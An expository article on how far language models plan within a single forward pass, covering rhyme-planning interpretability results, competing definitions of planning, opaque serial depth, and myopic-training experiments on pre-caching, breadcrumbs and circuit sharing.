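# How far ahead language models plan within a single forward pass

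## What planning inside a forward pass means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a forward pass, a program runs the text so far through all the network's layers to get a list of probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token from that list, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Planning within a forward pass means that, during one pass, the network computes something about words beyond the next token, and that this affects what it writes before it reaches them.

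A language model could in principle predict each next token from the preceding text without representing anything about later tokens. But researchers have found information about later tokens in the internal states of many models. Lookahead is the general term for this information, whatever its cause or use. How much lookahead counts as planning depends on the definition, which varies between researchers.

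### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Almost all current language models are transformers. Much of the vocabulary for describing their inner workings comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each position in the text has its own vector, which the layers modify one after another. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.

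Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it:

$$x_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $x_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of attention and the MLP. This running sum is the hidden state, also called the residual stream. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

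Attention matters most for planning. Each attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, and a single head contributes

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W x_j$$

The weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much the head copies from position $j$ to position $i$; a head "attends to" a position when this weight is large. The matrix $W$, which is learned in training, determines what the head copies. Because the sum stops at $i$, position $i$ receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so its hidden states don't depend on the text that follows.

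A model with many layers can work through intermediate results before it writes anything. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model completed it with "Austin". They found a representation of Texas as an intermediate step within the forward pass, and when they replaced it with one of California, the model wrote "Sacramento".

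### Where one pass ends and the next begins

Planning within a single forward pass means that the plan forms in one pass, even if carrying it out takes many. Suppose a model has just reached the line break in the middle of a couplet. The pass at that position produces probabilities for the first token of the new line, along with a hidden state at every layer. If those states already represent the word that will end the line, the model has formed its plan before writing any of the line. It then writes the line one token per pass, and each pass can read the stored states through attention.

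*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) identifies two attention heads that do this reading in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The heads, in layers 30 and 31, attend from every token of the second line to the last word of the first line and to the line break after it. What they copy makes a large difference at only a few tokens, usually towards the end of the line. The researchers altered the hidden state at the line break in layer 27 so that the model wrote towards a different rhyme. They then ran the model without that alteration, but set the output of the two heads to what it had been in the altered run. This reproduced between 59% and 93% of the alteration's effect on the next token in the four couplets they examined. Four couplets from one model are a small sample, and the result doesn't show whether other models rely on so few heads for this.

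In this example, a later position can use what layer 27 stored at an earlier one only from layer 28 upwards, because information moves forward along the text and up through the layers. It can get from the top of the network back to the bottom only through a written token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) concludes that a chain of consecutive computations cannot be longer than one forward pass unless it passes through a written token. Even if twenty passes use a plan, the hidden computation behind it has no more consecutive steps than a single pass allows.

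### Improvising a rhyme or choosing it first

The standard example is a couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A language model could produce the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", which rhymes with "grab it", by planning or by improvising. If it plans, it selects "rabbit" at the line break and then writes a line that can end in that word. If it improvises, it writes "His hunger was like a starving" without representing any particular ending. At the last position, one influence favours words that rhyme with "grab it", another favours words that make sense after "starving", and "rabbit" satisfies both. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected to find improvisation but instead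 found representations of "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.

The finished couplet doesn't show whether the model planned its rhyme. The words "like a starving" make an animal likely either way. A model trained on a lot of verse might also follow a line about carrots with words that suit "rabbit" from learned associations, without representing "rabbit" in advance. Different models may also do the same task in different ways. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no sign that it had represented "habit" early and used it to shape the words leading up to it.

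### Tools for looking inside

Researchers therefore examine hidden states, mostly with four tools.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a given fact from a hidden state. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used the simplest kind, which multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$, adds a bias $b$, and turns the result into probabilities over the vocabulary, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$. They trained it on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word the model would later write.

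A feature is a direction in the hidden state that represents one recognisable concept, such as rabbits or the end of a line of verse. Most single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers instead train a transcoder, a separate network that reproduces what an MLP computes using only a few active units at a time. They label each unit based on the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. An attribution graph then maps, for one prompt, which features caused others to activate and which led to the output.

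Steering means adding a vector to a hidden state, or changing the strength of a feature, and watching how the output changes. Maar and colleagues made their vectors by taking the average state at the end of lines with one rhyme and subtracting the average for lines with another. Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from a different prompt. If the state at a line break in a poem rhyming on "-ight" makes another poem rhyme on "-ight" when patched in, that state carries information about the rhyme.

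Whether a steering or patching result is evidence of planning depends on where the intervention is made. Strengthening "rabbit" at the last position before the rhyme makes a model more likely to write "rabbit" whether it plans or improvises. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) therefore splits the finding about Haiku into three claims: that the intervention works at only one position, that this position is the line break, and that features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. The first claim alone is compatible with improvisation if the position is right next to the output.

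### Four claims of increasing strength

Reports that a model "plans" can mean any of the following, and evidence for one is not yet evidence for the next.

1. A later word can be decoded from an earlier hidden state.
2. A representation in that state causes the model to write the later word. This is forward planning.
3. The same representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the later one. This is backward planning.
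4. The network compares several possible continuations and selects one because it serves a goal.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding alone shows very little. They give the example of a model that outputs "0, 2, 4, 6" and so on, where a probe could probably decode tokens far in advance even though the task needs no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses. Ma and Rui point out that in a couplet, attention may simply copy the rhyme sound from the previous word into the state at the line break, without any later computation using it. They call a state a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the coming rhyme from it unusually well, and a "causally active planning site" only if patching it redirects the rhyme. Decoding also doesn't show why the information is there. The network may store it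 because later positions need it (pre-caching), or features that serve the next token may also happen to be useful later (breadcrumbs).

Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, planning must meet two causal conditions. The first, forward planning, requires that a model given $n$ tokens have a representation of a token or concept $t$ that causes it to output $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k>1$ excludes the immediate next token. The second, backward planning, requires that the same representation also cause the model to produce a context that "licenses" $t$, meaning one in which $t$ fits.

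Their second example separates the two conditions. Given "The capital of Texas", a model will continue with "is" and then "Austin". It may well represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning, but the model would have written "is" anyway, because predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" because "accountant", the word after it, begins with a vowel. If a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an", the later word has influenced the earlier one.

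Maar and colleagues define the same two terms slightly differently. A model plans forward when it creates a state that encodes properties of a later goal token, and plans backward when it uses that state to generate the tokens before the goal. Only their definition of *successful* planning requires the state to cause the goal token, and it also requires the words in between to make the goal more likely. The same finding can therefore count as forward planning under their basic definition but only as decodability under Hanna and Ameisen's. The causal sense is more useful because it excludes information that the network encodes but doesn't use. In either sense, the plan may be for something less specific than a word, such as a group of rhyming words.

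Nainani and colleagues offer a third definition, based on subtracting a feature. The feature must promote a particular future token, and subtracting it must change the next token, change at least one token between that and the future one, and remove the future token from the output. This is stricter in that, read literally, it excludes "an accountant", where no token stands between the article and the noun, but laxer in that the words in between need only change, not suit the planned word. Such differences in definition may explain some of the disagreement over which models plan.

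The fourth claim is closest to the ordinary meaning of planning, which Hanna and Ameisen describe as reasoning about which actions to take, and in what order, to achieve a goal. Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and a comparison needs at least two candidates. But two candidates can be active simply because both rhyme, and the stronger one can prevail without the network evaluating the lines they would lead to.

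Theory also suggests that a model can do little elaborate planning in one pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result about Markov decision processes, problems in which each action changes the situation that later actions face. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit with few consecutive steps can solve such planning problems in general, so a network of limited depth should struggle to do much planning before it writes something down. This argument applies to hard problems as they grow, so it isn't evidence against a model picking one rhyme from a handful. Maar and colleagues similarly reply to sceptics that a line of verse needs only limited, heuristic planning.

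### Three ways to measure distance

"How far ahead" can mean a number of tokens. Nainani and colleagues report that the line break in the carrot couplet comes six tokens before the model predicts "rabbit". In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme word comes on average eight tokens after the line break.

But counting tokens can be misleading, because the structure of the text matters as much as the distance. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's probes did no better at eight tokens ahead than a guess from overall word frequencies, but at the line break of a couplet they did far better over the same average distance. It often makes more sense to measure planning in units of text, such as phrases, lines or paragraphs. A model that represents "rabbit" as the end of the next line is planning one line ahead, whether that line has six words or twelve.

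The third measure is the number of consecutive steps of computation, which can vary independently of the other two. Going from Dallas to Texas to Austin takes at least two steps but no lookahead, because the answer is the next token. A model can also predict the sequence "0, 2, 4, 6" far ahead with hardly any computation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined this measure precisely as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of elementary operations that does not pass through readable text. An elementary operation takes at most two inputs, so adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. These are limits set by the architecture, and a model may use far fewer steps. The bound also grows far more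 slowly than model size, increasing about 2.6 times for 27 times the parameters.

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that depth in open models depends mostly on the number of layers and has risen slowly in recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some proposed designs would increase depth by feeding hidden states from the end of one pass into the start of the next, which would let a chain of hidden computation continue through an entire text.

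## Training models that cannot prepare for later tokens

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) introduced the distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs and designed an experiment to tell them apart. In pre-caching, a position does work that helps later predictions but not its own. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, each position computes only what helps predict its own next token, and any use to later positions is a by-product.

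The blog post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives a likely example of pre-caching. A model that has just read "The Eiffel Tower" immediately retrieves facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is" wherever the tower stands. The location becomes useful only some words later, if the text mentions it.

Wu and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained in a way that removes any reward for pre-caching. If the altered models predict text about as well, breadcrumbs (features computed for the current token that also help with later ones) are enough for good prediction. Much worse predictions would mean that part of ordinary models' accuracy comes from preparing for later tokens.

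### How training rewards preparation

During training, a model predicts every next token in a text, and the loss measures how wrong those predictions are. The training procedure computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change with a small change to each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Writing out the gradient shows why training can reward preparing for later tokens, even though the loss at each position measures only the prediction of the next token.

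All positions share one set of weights, $\theta$. Suppose for a moment that each position $i$ had its own copy, $\theta_i$. Information moves only forwards through a text, so the loss $\ell_j$ at position $j$ depends on the copies $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_j$ and on no later ones. When all the copies are equal again, the chain rule gives the gradient of the total loss as a double sum:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

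For a text with three positions, this has six terms:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_1 + \nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_2 + \nabla_{\theta_3}\ell_3}_{i=j} \; + \; \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2 + \nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3 + \nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_3}_{i<j}$$

The terms with $i=j$ train each position to predict its own next token, and those with $i<j$ train earlier positions to prepare for later ones. For example, $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3$ measures how the error at position 3 would change if only the computation at position 1 changed. If storing some fact at position 1 would lower that error, this term moves the weights towards storing it, even when the fact doesn't help predict the next token at position 1.

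A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms with $i=j$ and 2,016 with $i<j$. Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient in saved training checkpoints of Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters. The part with $i=j$ was consistently larger, even though it has fewer terms.

The effect of position 1 on position 3 passes only through attention. The training text is fixed, so the model's prediction at position 1 doesn't influence the tokens it reads later. The terms with $i<j$ therefore reward a model for storing useful information. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that they don't reward it for choosing words that would make the rest of the text easier to predict. This can change once a model trains on text it wrote itself.

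### Myopic training and the myopia gap

Myopic training drops every term with $i<j$ and keeps the rest. Its aim is a model with weights $\tilde\theta$ such that

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

The last argument of $\ell_i$ is the weights used at position $i$, and the others are the weights used at earlier positions. A model is myopic if, given the hidden states it produced at earlier positions, no other weights would predict the next token better on average. Minimising the loss at each position wouldn't make a model myopic, because the positions share their weights. Training would also change the earlier hidden states to help the current position, which is pre-caching.

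The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one:

$$\min_{\tilde\theta \text{ myopic}} \ell(\tilde\theta) \; - \; \min_{\theta} \ell(\theta) \; \ge 0$$

It depends on the architecture and the data together, and it doesn't describe any particular trained model. For that, Wu and colleagues defined the local myopia bonus of a model with weights $\theta^*$:

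$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*, \theta) \Big)$$

The bonus is how much prediction would improve if the current position used weights devoted entirely to the next token, while the earlier hidden states still came from the original model. A large bonus would mean the model gives up accuracy at the current token to prepare for later ones.

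The researchers cut the gradient inside attention. A head's weight $A_{ij}$ depends on how well a query vector from position $i$ matches a key vector from position $j$, and the head copies a value vector from position $j$. Queries, keys and values are all hidden states multiplied by learned matrices. In myopic training, the keys and values of earlier positions come from a copy of the hidden state that the training procedure treats as a constant. The copy is numerically identical, so the forward pass doesn't change, but the error at position $i$ can no longer affect how position $j$ computes its hidden state.

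A myopic model can still read everything that earlier positions stored, and it can learn to read it better. The error at position $i$ still updates the matrices that produce keys and values, because Wu and colleagues count these matrices as part of the position that does the reading.

They also proved that this procedure leads to a myopic model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and depends more on the weights at the current position than on those at earlier ones. The loss of a real neural network isn't convex, so the proof is more a motivation for the method than a guarantee. The gaps below are also differences between two training runs, each of which may not have reached the best possible model of its kind.

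### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial task in which preparation clearly pays. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 0 or 1. If the switch is 0, the correct answer is just $x_n$. If it is 1, the answer is a sum of sines over the ten previous positions:

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

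A smaller version with three previous positions can be worked by hand. Let the first four numbers be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the switch at position 4 is 0, the answer there is 0.5. If it is 1, the answer is

$$\sin(1) + \sin(2) + \sin(3) \approx 0.84 + 0.91 + 0.14 = 1.89$$

A two-layer transformer can solve this by pre-caching. In layer 1, each position computes the sine of its own number and stores it. In layer 2, attention at position 4 reads the three stored sines with equal weight, and three times their average is 1.89. No position computes more than one sine.

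Without preparation, the earlier positions hold only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Position 4 has to bring in these numbers separately and compute all three sines in a single MLP. It can't average the numbers first, because $3\sin(10 \times 0.2)$ is 2.73, while the sum of the three sines is 1.89. In the full task, one layer would have to approximate a function of ten variables, and the error of a network of fixed size can grow very quickly with the number of variables. The model would also repeat work, since position 5 needs two of the same sines again. With preparation, the model stores each sine once, and up to ten later positions in the full task can use it.

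Myopic training never rewards a model for storing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, because the answer at that position is either $x_n$ or a sum over earlier numbers, and neither requires the sine of the current number.

Wu and colleagues trained two-layer models with 128-dimensional hidden states on 30 million sequences of 64 positions. They varied $p$, the probability that the switch is 1. They scored the models with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and divided it by $p$ because the sum appears at only a fraction $p$ of positions. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

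| Training | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Ordinary models solved the task almost perfectly at $p=0.3$. Myopic models were only a little better than always answering zero at $p=0.3$, and no better at $p=1$. Most surprisingly, the ordinary model learned to prepare even at $p=0.01$, where most of the preparation is wasted because the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%.

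Longer training would probably not have helped the myopic models. *Distillation of Do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), a summary that Wu reviewed, quotes a reply from the researchers that the ordinary model's loss was close to zero for most of the run, while the myopic model's loss stayed at its starting level throughout.

Probing the ordinary models layer by layer confirmed that they used the pre-caching solution. A linear probe can't recover $\sin(10x)$ from $x$ alone, because the linear correlation between the two is below $10^{-20}$, so a successful probe means the network has computed the sine. Before layer 1, the hidden state at position $n$ was correlated only with $x_n$. After layer 1, it also contained $\sin(10x_n)$, but no sines from earlier positions. After layer 2, it also contained the earlier sines, all along one shared direction, as expected if the network had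 stored their sum. The myopic models seemed to perform a crude version of the late computation.

### GPT-2 and Pythia on ordinary text

Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it. To test whether ordinary language requires it, Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model from 2019, which has 124 million parameters. They trained each model from random weights on the same 4.6 million texts from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset, with each text cut to 64 tokens.

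They trained an ordinary model, a myopic model, and a "locally myopic" model, which they used to estimate the local myopia bonus. The locally myopic model took its past hidden states from the finished ordinary model, so all of its own computation could go toward predicting the next token. A fourth model had no access to earlier hidden states. They scored the models by cross-entropy, the average of $-\log(\text{probability of the correct next token})$, for which lower is better.

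| Model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier states | 5.33 |

The myopia gap was 0.12, which means the ordinary model typically gave the correct token a probability of 3.8% and the myopic model 3.3%. Access to earlier states improved the ordinary model's score by 2.05. The myopic model got 1.93 of that improvement, or 94%, without any reward for preparing. The local myopia bonus was 0.02, so the ordinary model gave up very little accuracy at the current token. Wu and colleagues concluded that models of this size rely mostly on breadcrumbs.

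But 0.12 isn't negligible in language modelling. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary transformers on educational web pages and found that going from 131 million to 379 million parameters lowered cross-entropy by 0.21. The comparison is rough because the texts and their lengths differ, but it suggests that losing pre-caching raised GPT-2's cross-entropy by more than half the amount that nearly tripling its size would have lowered it.

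The gap also varied with position in the text. On passages from old books, the myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the very start, where there was little earlier text to draw on and it could use all its capacity to predict the next token. It soon fell behind as the amount of earlier text grew.

Wu and colleagues then used both methods to train eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in cross-entropy between the methods grew with model size, and scores on language benchmarks showed a similar pattern. They took this as evidence that the larger models prepare for later tokens in a way that small ones can't.

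This result is weaker than it looks because the runs didn't start from random weights. The researchers thought their dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from Pythia's published checkpoints, which ordinary training had produced. The myopic models may have kept some of any pre-cached features that ordinary training had built, which would make the gap too small. But they also had to adapt to myopic training during a short run, while the ordinary models continued with the same kind of training as before. That would make the gap too large, perhaps more so in larger models, where more would have to change. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

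### Multiplication and filler tokens

The gap was much clearer in arithmetic than in prose. Wu and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 architecture on 10 million multiplication problems with numbers of up to eight digits. They gave each digit its own token, wrote the numbers with the units first, and padded them with zeros to the same length. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

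Both models were nearly perfect when either number was short. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. With the eight-digit number first, the gap narrowed to 51% versus 41%. When both numbers had eight digits, both models failed completely.

The padding zeros are filler tokens, which carry no useful information but still give the model a forward pass each. An ordinary model could use those passes to work on the product, but myopic training doesn't reward this, because the token after a padding zero is easy to predict without any multiplication. Wu and colleagues padded numbers of up to five digits to either five or ten places. With more padding, the ordinary model's accuracy rose, reaching 99% on pairs of five-digit numbers, while the myopic model's fell from 39% to 5%. The researchers suggest that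 the longer input made it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

This is good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to use empty positions for computation. The evidence comes only from accuracy, since the researchers didn't examine the hidden states at the zeros. Multiplication is also more like the sine task than like prose. The digits of the problem are random, so almost no computation helps to predict them, and nearly all the useful computation at those positions prepares for the answer.

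### What a small gap leaves open

If a myopic model does nearly as well as an ordinary one, then a model can predict well without preparing, but ordinary models may still prepare. Wu and colleagues make this point by splitting the gap between the two models into two parts. A myopic model gains something at the current token because it doesn't use capacity on later ones, and it loses something at later tokens because it has prepared nothing for them. The gap is the loss minus the gain. Both could be large and nearly cancel, and then an ordinary model would get only a small overall benefit from putting a lot of its capacity into preparation.

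They introduced the local myopia bonus to check for this, and in GPT-2 the bonus was small. However, the bonus measures how much preparing for later tokens worsens prediction of the current one, and some preparation may barely worsen it. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a familiar name. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that models will probably use most of their computation at such tokens to prepare for later ones. A model could therefore do a good deal of preparation and still have a bonus of 0.02, if the preparation mostly used capacity that would otherwise be idle.

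The length of the texts also matters, because the myopic GPT-2 fell further behind as the preceding text grew longer. The texts were only 64 tokens long, which is a few sentences. That is enough for a couplet, so the experiments could in principle have detected the kind of preparation that rhyming needs, but they could not have detected preparation for text that comes pages later.

Breadcrumbs are also compatible with planning, because the hypothesis concerns why training produced a feature, while Hanna and Ameisen define planning by what the feature does. In their example, anticipating "accountant" helps a model predict the next word, "an", so the terms with $i=j$ reward it, and myopic training would keep that reward. The same may be true of a rhyme, if knowing the last word of a line helps to predict the first. Myopic training removes the reward for information that is useful *only* later,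 so a myopic model could still plan in this sense. An ordinary model could also pre-cache a great deal without planning anything.

### Later experiments

No published myopic training run appears to have used a model larger than the largest Pythia model, which has 2.8 billion parameters and is small by current standards. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports the closest thing to a replication, an informal experiment at Conjecture, an AI safety company, with four ordinary and four myopic transformers from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopia hurt performance very little at the smallest size and more as the models grew. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each architecture, and the post doesn't mention starting from ordinary checkpoints, so the main weakness of the Pythia runs may not apply. But they published no figures and warned readers not to treat the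 result as strong evidence.

How much myopic training raises the loss depends on more than model size. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on simple children's stories and got a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without, a gap six times that of GPT-2. Part of the difference from GPT-2 may come from the method. They describe stopping the gradient after the model has computed the keys and values, so the matrices that produce these can't learn from how other positions use them, whereas Wu and colleagues allowed this learning.

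Other researchers have cut the gradient between positions for practical reasons, usually to save computation. The model in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) compresses each sentence into a vector that later sentences can read. Blocking the gradient from later sentences to these vectors raised perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) from 29.8 to 35.0. This is an increase of 0.16 in cross-entropy, close to the 0.12 for GPT-2, even though the model could still learn to prepare within a sentence. *Focused Transformer* (2023), which studied long texts, also found that a model predicts better when the gradient can reach the keys and values it stored earlier.

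Monea and colleagues start from the same division of the gradient but keep the part that rewards preparation. They propose that predicting the next token and storing information for later ones compete when both use the same hidden state, so their modified transformer separates the two by adding an extra slot after every token. The token's own slot stores information for later positions, and the extra slot predicts the next token. Later positions can read each extra slot for only 64 tokens before the model discards it.

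Separating prediction from storage lowered cross-entropy at all five model sizes tested, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.68 billion. The researchers expect the advantage to keep growing with scale. But the extra slots also nearly double the computation, and one of the controls suggests that this explains the growth. That control had the same extra slots but used them for both prediction and storage. It improved on the ordinary transformer by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest, so the separation itself accounts for about 0.02 at every size.

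*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) removed the difference in computation. It compared an ordinary transformer with one split into two towers with separate weights, one for storing and one for predicting. The two models were matched in computation and had 92 million non-embedding parameters each. Separating the towers lowered cross-entropy by 0.027. Letting every layer of the predicting tower read the storing tower's final layer lowered it by another 0.037, but that changes both what information is available and where the model stores it.

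The local myopia bonus in GPT-2, the separation effect that remains in Monea and colleagues' comparison, and the one in Kim's are all between 0.02 and 0.03. These are different quantities from different setups, but they all indicate that an ordinary transformer loses little by using one hidden state for both jobs. The gap of 0.12 suggests that the benefit of preparation is several times larger than this drawback.

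Kim's design also gives some idea of what models store for later use. Probes on the top layer of the storing tower predicted the next token poorly, with a loss of 4.8 to 5.4, compared with 3.5 to 3.7 for the predicting tower and 5.24 for a guess based only on the current token. But at each position, the storing tower kept a record of the previous token all the way to its top layer. Later positions use such records to find an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copy what followed it. When Kim disabled the three attention heads that did most of this recording, loss on tokens that the model could have copied rose by 0.095 to 0.202. Much of what a model prepares for later positions may therefore be an index of the text it has already read, rather than a prediction of the words to come.

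## Why models learn features that do not help the next token

Besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, weight sharing can lead a position to hold information that is useful later. A transformer runs the same weights at every position, so if training builds a feature because it is useful in one place, the network will also compute it in places where it is useless.

Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. They wanted to know how training for next-token prediction produces features that an optimal predictor of the next token could do without.

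### Three parts of the training signal

Their method splits the gradient from the point of view of one hidden state, at position $i$ and layer $k$. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $\bar\ell_j$ be the same loss when the training procedure treats that one hidden state as a constant. The two have the same value but different gradients, because $\bar\ell_j$ ignores every effect that passes through the chosen state. The total gradient is then

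$$\nabla_\theta \sum_j \ell_j = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta(\ell_i - \bar\ell_i)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \sum_{j>i} (\ell_j - \bar\ell_j)}_{\text{pre-caching}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \sum_j \bar\ell_j}_{\text{circuit sharing}}$$

The direct part of the gradient trains the state to help predict its own next token, and the pre-caching part trains it to help predict later ones. The last part doesn't pass through the state, but it still changes the weights that compute the state.

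An artificial task called Majority shows how this works. The model reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, such as A B A C A B A C B A. The next ten tokens all repeat whichever token was most frequent in the first ten (here A, with five), or are drawn from the tied tokens if there is a tie. The model needs the token counts at position 10 to predict the next token, but they don't help at position 4, because the fifth token is random. An attention head that counts tokens at position 10 still counts them at position 4, because it uses the same weights at both positions.

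Rofin and colleagues removed each source separately. They used myopic training to remove pre-caching, and they removed circuit sharing by using one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest. Probes had the most trouble reading the current leader from the first ten positions when both sources were missing, and restoring either one helped. The myopic model with shared weights still solved the task perfectly.

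They also traced where each feature came from during training. They trained a model once and fitted a probe to it, which gave a direction $w$ for the feature. Then they repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. At each step they measured how much each part of the gradient reduced the mismatch

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot x_\theta - w \cdot x_{\theta^*}\big)^2$$

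where $x_\theta$ is the hidden state in the model so far and $x_{\theta^*}$ the one in the finished model. The sum of these reductions is the influence of that part. In Majority, the feature for the leading token came mostly from circuit sharing at the early positions, and the pattern flipped at position 10, where the next token first depends on it.

If a probe finds information that a position doesn't need for its own prediction, the model may be preparing for later tokens, or it may be running a computation that is only useful elsewhere.

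### Circuits with two attention layers

Circuit sharing can only spread a feature that training rewards at some position. Some features don't help predict the next token at any position, so a model can learn them only through pre-caching.

A harder version of the task, Conditioned Majority, needs such a feature. The second half now repeats the token that most often came straight after an A. In B A C A C B A B C C, the tokens after the three As are C, C and B, so the answer is C. A two-layer transformer can solve this as follows. In layer 1, each position attends to its left neighbour and records whether that token is an A, which marks positions 3, 5 and 8. In layer 2, position 10 attends to the marked positions, which hold two Cs and one B.

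The mark never helps predict the next token at the position that holds it. In the first half that token is random, and in the second half it depends on marks made earlier. No position receives a direct training signal to make the mark, so circuit sharing can't spread the behavior from one position to others. The only signal comes from the loss at later positions, and myopic training removes it. Myopic models got the first token of the answer right 76% of the time, while ordinary models got it right at least 99% of the time.

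The same argument applies to any circuit in which a second attention layer reads something that a first layer wrote only for that purpose. In the trained models, pre-caching clearly produced the mark when the two halves had separate weights. When they shared weights, however, no part of the gradient stood out, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a less robust shortcut.

In real text, more than in this task, features that help later positions can also help predict the next token. For example, the token after "York" is easier to predict if the model has stored the fact that the previous token was "New". Myopic training therefore directly encourages the model to store the previous token at each position, and later positions use this record to copy repeated phrases. This may be one reason myopic GPT-2 lost so little.

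### Othello and children's stories

Othello is a board game in which players capture their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. Researchers use OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on lists of legal moves, to study whether a network that only predicts moves also tracks the board. Earlier work found that it does, but unreliably, especially when boards with different discs allow the same next moves.

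Rofin and colleagues explain both findings. They counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. Probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers. For useless squares, the direct signal's influence was indistinguishable from zero, but the influences of circuit sharing (95% interval 2.9 to 9.9, in arbitrary units) and pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1) were both positive, so the network still learned these squares, though less well than useful ones.

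These intervals come from a single training run and 16 central squares. Circuit sharing also includes whatever was learned at other positions through pre-caching, so its larger share doesn't mean that pre-caching mattered little to the model as a whole.

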